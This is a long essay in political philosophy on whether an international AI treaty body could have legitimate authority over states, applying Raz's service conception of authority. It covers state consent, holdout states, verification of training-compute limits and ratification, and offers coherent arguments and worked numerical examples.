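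Decisions about domestic uses of AI mostly belong to the state. Whether an AI system may mark school exams or assess claims for disability benefit affects few people abroad, and countries have different ideas of what teachers and officials are for. The importance of deciding for oneself can also vary among those subject to the same authority. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The independence condition is easily met for a member who does not care about such toys, but it may not be met for a member for whom the decision is an important exercise of autonomy. A common rule on AI in exams might similarly be harmless in a country that regards marking as a chore and intrusive in one that regards it as part of teaching.

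A domestic use of AI can be unacceptable even if a treaty's authority over it would fail the independence condition. A government that uses AI to find and jail its critics wrongs them, whether or not a treaty body has any authority over its police. Some uses are domestic only in a geographical sense. An AI system that could launch nuclear missiles would be located on the state's own territory, but other countries would have good reason to want a common rule about it.

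The values that AI systems express are the hardest to sort, because the word "values" covers very different things. One country might want a tutoring program to teach children to respect their elders, while another might want it to encourage them to argue. A treaty body should not choose between these. But developers also use "values" to mean a system's tendency to let people shut it down or to refuse to help with a biological weapon. Those tendencies could affect everyone, so rules about them belong with the limits on dangerous training. A treaty would do better to specify the behaviour it forbids than to require AI systems to have good values.

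### What the independence condition leaves open

Raz considered the objection that the independence condition only repeats the problem. Someone who objects to authority thinks that acting on one's own judgement matters most, so it doesn't help to tell him that authority is legitimate wherever doing so matters less.

Raz did not try to refute this. He accepted that the condition merely frames the question and does little to solve the problem. Most of his answer comes from the normal justification thesis. People value their power of judgement because it helps them do what they have reason to do, but they already use other means to the same end, such as jumping back from a fire by instinct, taking advice, and relying on alarm clocks and speed limiters. Following an authority can be another of these means.

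This reply is reasonable, but it leaves most of the judgment to whoever applies the test. A government that invokes sovereignty against a training limit has to explain what its people would lose by accepting it, and the other states have to explain what the limit would achieve.

Sometimes nobody will be able to compare the importance of independence with that of acting rightly. Suppose a small country wants to train a large model in its own language, so that its children do not grow up talking only to foreign systems. The training run would exceed the treaty's limit and carry a tiny risk to everyone else. Raz held that independence and acting rightly can sometimes be compared, since the reasons for independence are also reasons that a person can satisfy or fail to satisfy. But he conceded that the two may often be incommensurable, and that it is then undetermined whether someone is subject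 to an authority, a result he called uncomfortable. Negotiators might avoid it in this case by letting the country train the model under close supervision.

### Authority that nobody can recognise

Raz included the knowability condition because he thought people can reliably get an authority's help only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what the directives are. If two treaty bodies issued different limits and no government could tell which was competent, even the better body would have no authority.

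A body's legitimacy must be something a reasonable inquiry would reveal, though a government doesn't need to have proof of it already. The inquiry should be more thorough when more is at stake. For an AI treaty, this could mean years of testing and inspection, because trusting the wrong body could do enormous harm.

Placani's first criticism of the condition uses a distinction, which Raz also used, between believing something and accepting it, or acting as if it were true. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a person believes that a tall ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until she has checked, because so much depends on it. According to Placani, the normal justification thesis can show only that a subject would do well to act as if an authority were legitimate. That gives the subject a practical reason to obey, but no evidence that the authority is legitimate.

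Raz could answer that, on his theory, an authority is normally legitimate because it meets the conditions, so evidence that a treaty body meets them is also evidence of its legitimacy. He allowed that other moral considerations sometimes matter, and Placani's gap remains in those cases. For example, if a few states seized control of a body by force and it then issued excellent limits, governments might do well to follow the limits while doubting the body's right to set them.

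A government may also be wrong about a treaty body. As with the woman who mistook poison for gin, its false belief would explain what it did without justifying it. Placani, drawing on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, allows that the government might still have an excuse. A government that gave up a valuable training run on the orders of a treaty body secretly paid by a rival would have had no duty to obey, though its mistake might be entirely understandable.

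Placani also argues that a subject who cannot weigh independence against acting rightly cannot know whether the independence condition is met. She further objects that Raz never fully explained "right reason", the standard by which a subject is supposed to judge the authority's help. People with different values and traditions may disagree about that standard, and subjects can seldom tell from a rule which considerations its makers took into account or how much weight they gave them.

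This last complaint is serious for a treaty body that publishes only numbers. If it announced a lower training limit without saying why, a government could not tell whether it had given any weight to the medicines that the limit would delay. Publishing its reasons would help a great deal, although some of the evidence might be too dangerous to publish. But governments with very different values can judge whether a body helps prevent an accidental epidemic without first agreeing on a theory of reasons.

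Placani also reports Martin's argument that Raz's theory makes conflicting demands on subjects. They have to keep assessing whether the authority helps them, but the pre-emption thesis excludes the reasons they would use to do so. As in the case of the soldier, however, the thesis rules out only acting on those reasons, so a government could review a treaty body's record every five years and obey its decisions in the meantime.

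### A government that refuses to believe

Another difficulty is whether a subject must believe that the authority is legitimate or only be able to find out whether it is. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, argues that Raz's work supports both views.

Raz claimed that people under authority remain self-reliant, because "it is one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another". That seems to require belief, since someone who obeys out of fear, or because an official has manipulated him, may do what his reasons require without making that judgement. In 1979 Raz had also written that reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgement of what ought to be done, all things considered. Kirby concludes that the theory supports these claims only if belief is a condition of authority.

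But Raz also defended perfectionism, the view that governments may act on true beliefs about what makes a life good, and he recognised that some citizens have false ones. If authority required belief, a citizen who rejected the government's values could escape its authority because he was wrong. Kirby argues that the theory can support perfectionism only without a belief condition, so Raz seems to have to choose between the two.

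For an AI treaty, it is better to require only that a state be able to find out whether the treaty body is competent. Otherwise, a government could escape the body's authority by refusing to look at the evidence. The drawback is that a state may have a duty to obey a body whose authority it sincerely denies, so Raz could no longer say that its obedience must come from its own judgement. That seems acceptable when the state's mistake could kill people in other countries. It would be much harder to accept if the treaty body claimed authority over what citizens should value.

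### Checking what rivals do

In the trust game described earlier, a state should hold back from racing only if the chance that its rival will hold back is above 2/3. The rival will try to appear to be holding back whether or not it is, so the state needs some way to check.

Some of the evidence is hard to hide, because training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. An inspector who knows how many chips a site contains can calculate the most computation it could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at an average of 40 per cent of full speed. It would perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If that were the treaty's limit for a single model, a secret site with only 1,000 such chips could reach it in less than ten months.

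This calculation gives only an upper limit. It doesn't show whether the chips were used that month to train one forbidden model or ten permitted ones, or to answer customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need information from the equipment or from the people who work with it, but the owners would want to protect their secrets.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The study covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so the secret site with 1,000 would be a harder problem. According to the study, many of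 the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and the methods need safeguards against abuse.

Checks don't have to be perfect to give a state a reliable belief. Suppose inspectors never raise false alarms, and a state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is complying. If the inspectors miss half of all cheating, a clean report raises the state's estimate to 2/3. The state has reason to hold back only if its estimate is above 2/3, so the inspectors would have to miss less than half. A more suspicious state, which starts at 20 per cent, would need inspectors who miss less than one case of cheating in eight.

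Several mediocre checks could satisfy even the suspicious state if they were independent. Four checks that each missed half of all cheating would together miss only one case in 16, and four clean reports would raise the state's estimate of the probability that its rival was complying from 20 to 80 per cent. But if all four missed the same half, because none could detect an undeclared data centre, the estimate would rise only to about 33 per cent. Negotiators should therefore consider whether the checks would fail for the same reason, as well as how many there are.

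States also differ in what they can find out alone. The United States might learn from satellites and spies that China was complying, while Uruguay did not know. If the treaty's benefit to each state depended on China's compliance, the treaty could then meet the knowability condition for the United States but not for Uruguay. Inspectors who reported to every party would reduce this difference without requiring the United States to reveal its spies.

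### Checking how well the treaty body judges

Even if a state knew exactly what its rivals were doing, it could still be unsure whether the treaty body judges well. Inspectors might prove that every country was keeping to a limit on computation that no longer had much to do with danger. A body might also set excellent limits without knowing who was breaking them.

What a state most needs to know about a treaty body depends on what the body does for it. If the body mainly sets a common limit, the state most needs to know that other states are keeping to it. If the body decides whether particular AI models are safe, the state needs evidence that those decisions are better than its own would be.

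A lack of disasters is poor evidence of that. Suppose a careless body approves 100 runs, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. It still has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. A careful body that approved only runs with a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly have a clean record too. If a state initially thought the body equally likely to be careful or careless, 100 runs without a disaster would raise its estimate of the chance that the body is careful from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent.

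States could learn more by testing the body on questions with known answers. They might give the body and their own experts the same 50 small models, some of which independent engineers had secretly trained to hide a harmful ability. If the body classified 46 correctly and a government's experts classified 38 correctly, that government would have some reason to defer to it. The test should also conceal each model's country of origin, since the body might be stricter with one country's models than with another's.

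Even a good result would be limited evidence, because a body that can find faults planted by engineers might miss a danger that nobody had imagined. The state's own experts might miss it too, and under Raz's test, the body needs only to do better than they would. A state could reasonably accept the body's authority over the kinds of model on which it had proved more accurate than those experts, and ask for further tests before accepting its authority over new kinds.

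## Whether a state can be bound without its consent

Raz's conditions for legitimate authority do not include consent. A limit on AI training that met those conditions would have authority over a government that never signed the treaty, just as safety rules for dangerous tools have authority over a worker who never agreed to them. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a treaty cannot create obligations for an outside state without its consent, and Article 35 requires that state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing.

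Many of the states that might stay out of an AI treaty have no large data centres, so their absence would do little harm. The hard case is a capable state that refuses to join. Suppose 120 countries agree not to allow training runs above a fixed size. Another country, with excellent engineers and several huge data centres, declines to join and announces that its own regulator will decide which runs are safe. The question is whether that country has a duty to keep to the limit.

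Lawyers for the parties to an AI treaty might look to customary law for a way to bind a state that refuses to join. *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* mentions several customary rules that appear to challenge the central role of consent, such as the immunity of foreign heads of state and the ban on torture. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* describes custom as resting, in effect, on tacit consent, because a state that persistently objects to a customary rule is not bound by it. A state that refuses to join the treaty could likewise object to a customary rule on AI from the start. A few rules, including those against slavery and genocide, bind even states that object, but none of them limits the training of AI models.

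The holdout therefore has a good legal defence. It may also have a moral one, because several philosophers think Raz's account makes authority too easy to acquire.

### Good advice and the right to command

Scherz quotes an example from the philosopher Leslie Green in which Carol is an excellent investment counsellor and David would certainly do best by following her advice. Green adds that there is no intrinsic value in David's managing his own money, so Raz's later independence condition would not rule out Carol's authority. Yet Carol has no authority over David's investments. Green concludes only that David would be justified in giving her that authority, and that she would be justified in having it if he did.

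A treaty body would be in Carol's position if its economists knew exactly how the holdout state should subsidize AI companies to make itself richer.

The philosopher John Simmons makes a similar point about an efficient, charitable insurance company that sells good policies at fair prices. People who have not bought a policy owe the company nothing, and Simmons thinks the same is true of a just state and a person who has never agreed to its rule. "As long as I mind my moral business," he writes, other people can create good insurance companies and just states without acquiring any claim on him.

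Simmons makes an exception for cases where a person's refusal would affect how well he performs his duties to others. Someone who refuses to insure his own furniture risks only his furniture, but someone who drives without liability insurance may be unable to compensate a cyclist he injures, so his refusal isn't only his own business. A state that refuses to join an AI treaty is more like the uninsured driver. However, drivers may choose their insurer, and the state could ask for a similar choice.

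The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to Raz on more general grounds. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, explain his view before siding with Raz. If a man steps on someone's foot, the victim can demand that he move and blame him if he doesn't. A bystander can make the same demand as a representative of the moral community. For Darwall, this standing to make demands and hold people accountable is essential to authority, and nobody can acquire it just by knowing what would be good for someone else. For example, a podiatrist who is certain that a stranger's shoes are ruining his feet still cannot order him to take them off.

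Darwall agrees with Raz that a real authority gives people pre-emptive reasons, but denies that the normal justification thesis can show who is able to give them. His slogan is "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." According to Star and Delmas, he thinks Raz's thesis gives the right answer only when the reasons an authority helps people act on already involve their accountability to one another.

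This objection helps the holdout less than it might seem to. The holdout already has a reason of Darwall's kind not to risk a catastrophe abroad, because the people it endangers can demand that it stop, much as the man with the sore foot can demand that someone stop standing on it. If keeping to the pact's limit is the best way to avoid endangering them, they can also hold the holdout to account for ignoring the limit.

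They could not demand everything in the treaty on this basis. A farmer in Kenya may be entitled to insist that the holdout not gamble with his life, but that doesn't mean he can insist that it pay an annual fee to a secretariat in Geneva. The treaty body would also have to explain how it came to speak for him, which would be fairly easy if Kenya had joined. If Kenya had stayed out too, the farmer would still have his complaint against the holdout, but he would not have asked the treaty body to pursue it.

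### Why this pact and not another

A theory of authority has to explain what connects particular subjects to a particular ruler. Simmons calls this the particularity requirement, and the driver's question about which insurer to use is an example of it. Someone can admire Norway's laws and agree that people should support just governments without coming under Norway's authority. Enoch's passenger also lacked such a connection when she first shouted.

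Suppose a second group of 30 countries has its own AI pact. The larger pact limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and the smaller pact allows three times as many. The holdout could comply with both by keeping to the lower limit. But if each treaty body required exclusive access for its own inspectors, to stop the other side's inspectors from stealing secrets, the holdout could not obey both. It might do better by following either body than by acting alone, so on a literal reading of the normal justification thesis, both would have a claim to authority over it.

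Raz returned to this kind of criticism in 2006. He described moderate critics who accept that an authority must satisfy the normal justification thesis but think a political authority also needs a special connection with the people it governs. He examined two possible sources of that connection: consent and identification with a political community, which could include belonging to it. On his own account, the service an authority provides can be enough. He had tried to make his theory exhaustive but admitted he had no argument that nothing else could establish an authority.

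Raz's theory does connect ruler and ruled in one way. Star and Delmas report that he thought there was a strong case that no political authority can be legitimate unless people largely recognise and obey it, because the case for having one rests mostly on its ability to solve coordination problems. A plan for a world AI agency that exists only on paper has no authority over anyone, however good it is. Many bodies might have provided the service, but usually only one is in a position to do so.

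As with the two rival treaty bodies described earlier, the holdout would have reason to prefer the pact that most countries with large data centres had joined. But if members of the two pacts owned 45 and 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the holdout could reasonably choose either, or press the two groups to merge.

Recognition by other states does less to make an authority legitimate than recognition by the people it governs. Raz suggested that the legitimate government of Poland in 1940 was arguably the one in exile in London, even though it had no power over the population. Its legitimacy depended on recognition by most Poles and some foreign countries. An AI treaty body recognised by every state except the one it sought to direct would be like a Polish government in exile that every other country recognised but Poles did not.

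The comparison is imperfect because a treaty body can change the holdout's situation even if the holdout doesn't recognize it. If the body keeps 120 other countries from racing, the holdout can be careful at less risk. Raz can therefore explain why the holdout should pay attention to this pact in particular. He still needs to explain why ignoring the pact would be wrong, whereas David would only be unwise to ignore Carol. The answer depends on the reasons the pact serves.

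### Danger to other peoples

Scherz imagines being alone on a desert island with loudspeakers that issue commands. Even if the commands reflect complete knowledge of the island and her goals, she does nothing wrong if she ignores them. Her reasons are self-regarding, meaning they concern only the value of her actions for herself. She argues that in such matters nobody has authority over a person without further authorisation, such as consent.

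If a second castaway arrives on the island and drinks from the same stream, the first can no longer decide where to dig a latrine as if it concerned only her. Other-regarding reasons, which come from an action's effects on other people, can support authority in a way that self-regarding ones cannot. For Scherz, the most important is the duty to respect other people as equally free to direct their own lives. People who live near one another inevitably interfere with one another, so they need common rules to settle what each may do.

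Scherz thinks these duties make authorisation unnecessary only for a time. A state has to exist before it can hold a fair election, so the first government cannot get its authority from one. It can have provisional authority while it sets up the institutions through which people can authorise it as equals. Scherz counts both consent and a democratic vote as kinds of authorisation.

For international institutions, she distinguishes three kinds of purpose:

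- purposes that states have a duty to pursue for the sake of other peoples, such as peace and a stable climate;
- purposes that they have a duty to pursue for people under their own rule, such as protecting human rights;
- purposes that they may pursue or not, such as increasing trade and investment.

A state is free to refuse a trade deal even if the deal would make it richer, but it is much less free to refuse a treaty whose purpose is something the state has a duty to do.

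Preventing an AI catastrophe belongs in the same category as keeping the peace and protecting the climate, because an engineered epidemic or an AI system beyond human control would not stop at the border of the country that produced it. A holdout state has no right to decide how much danger other countries should face, even if it argues that the risk to its own citizens gives it every incentive to be careful. A drunk driver also risks his own life, and nobody thinks this gives him a right to decide how much danger other road users should face.

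The holdout could say instead that its training run would benefit foreigners, perhaps by producing a cure for malaria. That is a serious reason in favour of the run, but the people who would receive the medicine would also bear the risk, and the holdout has not asked them. The prospect of a cure is a reason for states to decide together, taking malaria into account, rather than to let one government decide alone.

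A very small risk to people abroad is not enough to bind a state without its consent. Almost everything a country does carries some such risk, so states would otherwise have almost nothing left to decide for themselves. A training run with a one-in-10-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of less than one death. Ordinary factories have a higher expected toll, and most people leave them to national regulators. Whether a holdout can claim the decision as its own therefore depends partly on the evidence that the run is dangerous.

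An AI pact could also contain rules that serve only its members' prosperity. A rule requiring every AI company to keep its customers' data in a member state, for example, would have a commercial purpose, and the holdout could refuse it as freely as it could refuse a trade deal. Founders might also disguise a commercial rule as a safety rule, for instance by setting the training limit just above their own companies' largest planned run and just below the holdout's. The holdout would therefore have good reason to ask for the calculations behind the limit.

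Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, argues that unrestricted state consent can undermine the sovereignty it is supposed to protect. Dangerous AI would be a clear example. If the holdout could approve any run it liked, it would have complete control over its own policy, but every other country would lose some control over whether its own people survived.

Scherz's argument defeats most claims that an issue is nobody else's business, but she says that showing a given institution has authority over the issue takes a further step. She also takes seriously an argument, which she traces to Kant, that states, unlike individuals in a state of nature, already more or less secure the rule of law at home, and that forcing them into a common institution could damage it. She concludes that consent is important but not strictly necessary.

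### What a state owes if it refuses

Tasioulas's use of Raz, which he directed against American claims to exemption, is the least favourable to a state that refuses to sign. If a common limit on AI training is one of the universal norms that states need in order to respect other peoples' self-determination, that state is bound by the limit even though it hasn't signed.

Tasioulas would probably not call this a duty under the treaty, however. In an essay on Ronald Dworkin, he says that a treaty rule binds a state as a treaty rule only if the state has consented, and that the duty to keep a treaty is like the duty to keep a promise. He thinks legitimate authority is a better model for customary law. On this view, the holdout could have a duty to keep to the same limit as everyone else, but only if the limit had become a general norm that passed Raz's test. A limit that 120 countries adopted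 last spring would be a weaker candidate than one that nearly every country had followed for 20 years.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives consent a larger role, defending it on broadly democratic grounds in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015). He argues that states are by far the most important means ordinary people have of holding large political institutions to account. No international body answers directly to these people, but their state's power to withhold consent gives them an indirect say in the rules that govern them, provided the state represents them. José Luis Martí calls this view statist but very qualified, because it makes a state's sovereignty conditional on helping to fulfil certain global aims.

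Christiano calls five aims morally mandatory: international security, the protection of people against serious and widespread human rights violations, the avoidance of global environmental catastrophe, the relief of severe poverty, and a decent system of trade. He thinks that virtually any moral outlook would recognise these aims and that states cannot achieve them without large-scale cooperation. Someone who dislikes a chess club can join another or give up chess without doing anything wrong, but a state that dislikes a climate treaty is still morally required to pursue the aim of avoiding environmental catastrophe.

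Christiano's list of aims does not mention AI, but a serious danger from AI would come under international security. The holdout might object that it has formally accepted these aims, as all states have, but has never accepted that advanced AI is dangerous. This objection would be weak if the evidence of danger were good, because on Christiano's view legitimate institutions exist partly to settle disagreements about how to interpret the aims.

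Within these limits, a state may refuse a particular arrangement, since it can reasonably believe that another would work better. Scherz, who largely agrees with Christiano, writes that Christiano then expects the state to show how else it will contribute. The encyclopedia entry that Christiano co-wrote distinguishes reasonable refusals, which other states should respect, from unreasonable or irrational ones, which they need not respect.

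The holdout would have a reasonable case if it thought computation was a bad measure of danger and based its own limits on companies on tests of what their models could do. It might also refuse because the pact's founders had kept a permanent veto. It would have no case if it agreed the limit was sensible but stayed out to overtake the countries that kept to it.

If a holdout promises to contribute in another way, its contribution has to offset the risk it adds by not following the pact's limit. Suppose the runs of all 120 members together carry a 10-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The holdout's runs would carry a 2-in-100,000 chance under the pact's limit, but carry 20 in 100,000 under its own rules. It offers to pay for safety research in the member states instead. That research would have to reduce the members' risk by 18 in 100,000, which is impossible because their total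 risk is only 10 in 100,000. The holdout could meet Christiano's demand only by making its own runs much safer.

This view is hard to apply because somebody has to decide whether a refusal is reasonable. The holdout will always think its own refusal is reasonable, and the members may call any refusal unreasonable if it costs their companies money. It would help if the holdout let scientists from countries outside the dispute examine its alternative to the treaty. The members could also set a deadline for producing one, since a government that still had no alternative after five years of dangerous training would have benefited from refusing and done nothing in return.

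The legal philosopher Dworkin would have given the holdout less choice. *Sovereign States and their International Institutional Order* (Besson 2020) explains the argument of his posthumous paper, "A New Philosophy for International Law". A government that coerces people has a standing duty to improve its own legitimacy. Because its right to govern a territory comes partly from the international system, it has a duty to improve that system too. Unlimited sovereignty is one of the system's defects, because it prevents states from protecting their people against dangers they can only address together.

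States will disagree about which improvements to make, and Dworkin's answer is the principle of salience. If a significant number of states with a significant population have agreed on a code of practice, other states have a duty to subscribe to it, as long as wider acceptance would make both the new subscriber and the international order more legitimate. Other considerations can outweigh this duty. Dworkin thought the principle already bound every state to the United Nations Charter, the Geneva Conventions and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which the United States and China have never ratified.

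Under Dworkin's principle of salience, a state should join the pact that most states have joined rather than another one. But the number of states and people covered by an AI pact is a poor guide to its usefulness. A hundred countries with 4 billion inhabitants might agree on a training limit while owning 3 per cent of the world's AI chips. Their pact would be salient in Dworkin's sense, but a state with half of the chips could do more for safety by starting another one.

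Tasioulas makes several objections to the principle. The principle does not specify how large an improvement must be, or how to weigh it against what a state gives up. It could require a state to join an arrangement that is far worse than an equally demanding alternative, even if the founders chose it from suspect motives, as they might if they set a training limit to suit their own companies. It also ignores differences in responsibility. A country whose companies had caused an AI accident should arguably accept heavier burdens than a poor country that had never trained a large model.

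Tasioulas also criticises how Dworkin identified the law. Dworkin asked what rules an imaginary international court should enforce if it had jurisdiction over every state and effective sanctions. Tasioulas replies that states negotiate knowing that no such court exists, and might never have agreed to the same rules if it did. A government might accept a training limit that diplomats discuss once a year but refuse the same limit if judges could order it to dismantle a data centre. It is hard to see why any state should have to submit to the stronger arrangement because 120 states accepted the weaker one.

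Besson is more sympathetic to Dworkin but thinks he underestimated consent. Like him, she denies that consent is what makes international law legitimate. She treats it as a democratic qualification, comparable to voters' approval of a law. A vote is valuable because it treats people as equals when they disagree, even though the losers have not consented to the result. Similarly, a state's power to refuse protects its people's self-determination against imperialism, and its acceptance of a rule helps show which rules have wide support.

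This would give a democratic holdout some protection. If its voters had rejected the pact after an honest debate, other governments should hesitate before telling them that they are bound anyway. But Besson excludes refusals that would undermine basic equality and dignity, and she writes in her work on state consent and disagreement that this "democratic state exception" requires respect for basic political equality. A dictator who had consulted nobody could not easily claim the exception. A democracy that wanted to risk foreigners' lives arguably could not either, because its voters would be putting their own wishes above other people's survival.

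Christiano's position suits AI best while the danger is uncertain and nobody knows which kind of limit works. A second regulator with a different method might find a flaw that 120 governments have missed. The argument for letting a state use its own method weakens as the evidence for one limit improves, or if a single dangerous training run anywhere could make everyone else's restraint useless. The holdout's duty would then be closer to the one Dworkin described.

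### Obeying, joining and being coerced

A strong young man in a village may have a duty to join the volunteer fire brigade if it is short of people. If he doesn't join, others may criticize him, but the captain cannot discipline him for missing a drill. During a fire, he must still move his car out of the fire engine's way. If he refuses, the crew may push the car into a ditch, and their right to do so doesn't depend on whether he should have joined.

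A state can likewise have a duty to join a pact without being bound by it. Raz held that some political duties do not depend on belonging to a community or being subject to its laws. His example was John Rawls's duty to support just institutions, which he said applies to everyone, wherever the institutions are. The holdout might breach such a duty by staying out of a fair and effective pact. Its neighbours could press it for an explanation, but they could not fine it for breaking the pact's paperwork rules.

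The holdout might also have a duty to follow one of the pact's rules without having a duty to join. If its government would judge its own companies' runs less accurately than the treaty body would, as in the earlier example of the leading AI state, the limit could bind it morally, as long as the other conditions were met. The members' budget and voting rules would not bind it. Inspection is an intermediate case. The holdout may have to let somebody check its data centres, because other countries can't otherwise know whether they are safe, but it could reasonably ask for inspectors from a neutral country.

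A treaty body that respected Article 34 would give orders only to the parties, so the holdout would have no order to disobey. Raz allowed that a body can have authority without claiming it, so the treaty body might still have a power over the holdout that it was not using. It would begin to use that power if it published the treaty's limit as a standard for every government. Until then, the holdout's duty would be to avoid endangering other people, and the treaty's limit would be good evidence of what that duty requires.

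If the treaty body did address the holdout, the holdout could draw on Viehoff's point about fair procedures and complain that it had no vote on the limit. This complaint is weak if the holdout could join immediately on the same terms as everyone else, but strong if the founders would admit it only with fewer rights than their own.

Coercion needs its own justification, but it does not require a right to rule, as in the case of an army that occupies a territory after a just war. Raz's own example was locking up people with dangerous diseases to protect the public. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states outside the treaty, and these restrictions do not require authority over those states.

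Refusing to join would not be enough to justify coercion. A state that stayed out but permitted no dangerous runs might be a bad neighbour, but there would be no danger to prevent. The case for coercing a holdout depends on what it does in its data centres, as does the case for coercing a member that cheats.

Even a dangerous run would not justify every response. Suppose the holdout has nuclear weapons and is about to begin a run with a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths. An air strike on the data centre would prevent the run but carry a one-in-100 chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people. Its expected toll would be one million deaths, more than 12 times that of the run. The strike would also be illegal under the UN Charter, unless the attackers were acting in self-defence or the Security Council had authorised it. The members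 could instead cut off the supply of chips, which would be slower and less certain but would put fewer people at risk.

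## What a signature adds and when it fails to bind

Most of the states under an AI treaty would have ratified it, so in their case there is no need to explain how a treaty can bind a state that never agreed to it. But on Raz's account, ratification seems to add very little. Whether a training limit has authority over a state depends on whether it passes his test for legitimate authority, not on whether the state consented or its parliament voted for it.

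Governments evidently think ratification matters, since they argue about it for years. It can do any of the following:

- make a promise to the other parties;
- pick out one scheme among several;
- give other states evidence of how the ratifying state will behave;
- express a people's decision about how to govern itself.

### What ratification does

Even without a treaty, Brazil has a duty not to expose people abroad to a serious risk of catastrophe. If it ratified a treaty that limits training runs, requires a report every March and charges an annual fee, its promise would create new duties to file the report and pay the fee, and it would owe these duties to the other parties.

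If all the other parties agree that Brazil may skip this year's report, Brazil wrongs nobody by skipping it. But they can't permit Brazil to endanger people in countries outside the treaty. Raz similarly argued that he could not release anyone from the duty to protect the environment, because its effect on him was not the main justification for it.

Making a promise is different from obeying a directive. In a 2006 example from Raz, a host tells a guest that he is imposing on him an obligation to come to a party, provided that the guest agrees. By agreeing, the guest creates the obligation himself, and the host has only invited him in an odd way. Two governments that agree never to train a model above a stated size are in the guest's position.

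The case changes if the guest agrees to do whatever the host tells him from then on. He is then subject to the host's will even after he stops wanting to be, which Raz compared to a free person becoming a slave. A state does something similar, though much milder, when it ratifies a treaty that lets a majority or a treaty body revise the limits. Raz thought this kind of consent raised the moral problem of authority instead of solving it, because it doesn't explain why one act of agreement should put a person under another's direction for years. The only good justification he could find was that following the authority would help the person act on the reasons he has, and that justification does not depend on consent.

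Ratification can also settle which scheme a state will follow. If a state with 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power ratifies the larger of the two rival pacts described earlier, that pact's share rises from 45 to 55 per cent. Undecided states then have more reason to choose it, which strengthens its claim to authority. But a public announcement followed by years of compliance could have the same effect.

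Ratification is stronger evidence that a state will comply when states that intend to cheat are less likely to ratify. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival intends to comply. Governments that intend to comply ratify in 90 per cent of cases, and governments that intend to cheat ratify in 60 per cent. If the rival ratifies, the state should raise its estimate to 60 per cent. That is still too low for it to hold back in the trust game described earlier, which requires more than 2/3. If ratifying also meant admitting inspectors, perhaps only 30 per cent of cheats would do it, and the estimate would rise to 75 per cent. That could help the treaty pass Raz's test, but providing such evidence does not amount to having authority, since a reliable spy could provide it just as well.

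A people's decision to ratify bears on the independence condition. If voters have debated a treaty and chosen to let a treaty body set training limits, it is much harder to object that foreigners have taken the decision away from them. The treaty body may still be bad at setting those limits.

Raz considered a more ambitious version of this idea, in which an authority's decisions belong to the people they bind. When six friends plan a trip together, the group makes the decisions, rather than one friend or an outsider. The parties to a treaty could say the same of a limit they adopted together. Raz thought it desirable for people to identify with their political authorities in this way, but he did not make it a condition of legitimacy. Many Anglo-Irish people once felt that the Irish state was not theirs, but Raz thought it was. A new government doesn't escape the authority of its predecessor's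 AI treaty just because it despises the treaty.

### Why a promise binds

Raz held that consent creates an obligation only when there are reasons, independent of the consent, to treat it as binding. Those reasons also determine what kind of consent counts and which matters it can cover.

For an AI treaty, one such consideration is the need for assurance. A government may be willing to stop its own developers only if it can count on other governments to stop theirs, and that assurance would be very hard to get if no government could bind itself in advance. This need supports keeping to the limit even when a breach would do no harm. The government in the opening case, which expected to gain $15 billion from a harmless run, would therefore break its promise by approving the run.

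Nothing similar supports a promise between two governments to use AI to hunt down each other's exiles. Scherz also holds that states are not free to consent to some purposes, such as slavery and torture.

A promise can cover matters on which a treaty body has no authority. If a state promised to follow all of the body's rulings, it owes the other parties compliance even on training runs that its own scientists judge better than the body does. Raz denied that citizens have a general duty to obey the law, even in a just state. But in *The Obligation to Obey* he accepted that someone who consents to obey the law of a relatively just government acquires such a duty, a point he discusses at greater length in *Authority and Consent* (1981). The familiar difficulty is that hardly any citizens have consented, whereas states that join a treaty have done so deliberately and in writing.

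Raz is less favorable to consent in his 2006 article, where he wrote that the best one could say for consent theories was that they make people slaves of the decisions they took when young. A treaty with no way to withdraw could do this to a whole country, since a parliament that ratified it in 2027 would bind people in 2077 who had not been born when it voted. The two articles are consistent if how long the duty lasts depends on the reasons for it. Other states need a government to keep its word while they are planning around it, but they don't need it to keep forever to a limit that no longer has any connection with danger.

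Some philosophers doubt that promising has any moral power of its own. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, argues against natural normative powers, meaning abilities to create duties at will without relying on a social convention. He observes that the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius used the fiction of an implicit promise to explain why property conventions and civil law bind people. If Murphy is right, governments cannot make a treaty morally binding just by declaring themselves bound. The treaty's defenders would have to show what good the practice of keeping treaties does, but Raz already requires them to give such reasons.

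### Consent under pressure

During his national military service, Raz took an oath only because refusing would have meant a court martial. He did not think he "was ever bound to observe this coerced undertaking".

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention applies a similar rule to states. A treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. If a government ratified an AI treaty because a neighbour had threatened to bomb its data centres, the treaty would not legally bind it, however sensible its terms.

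Article 52 does not mention economic pressure. Some developing countries wanted it to, but the conference that adopted the convention instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A government that ratified an AI treaty only because a supplier had cut off its chips would therefore struggle to argue that the article made the treaty void.

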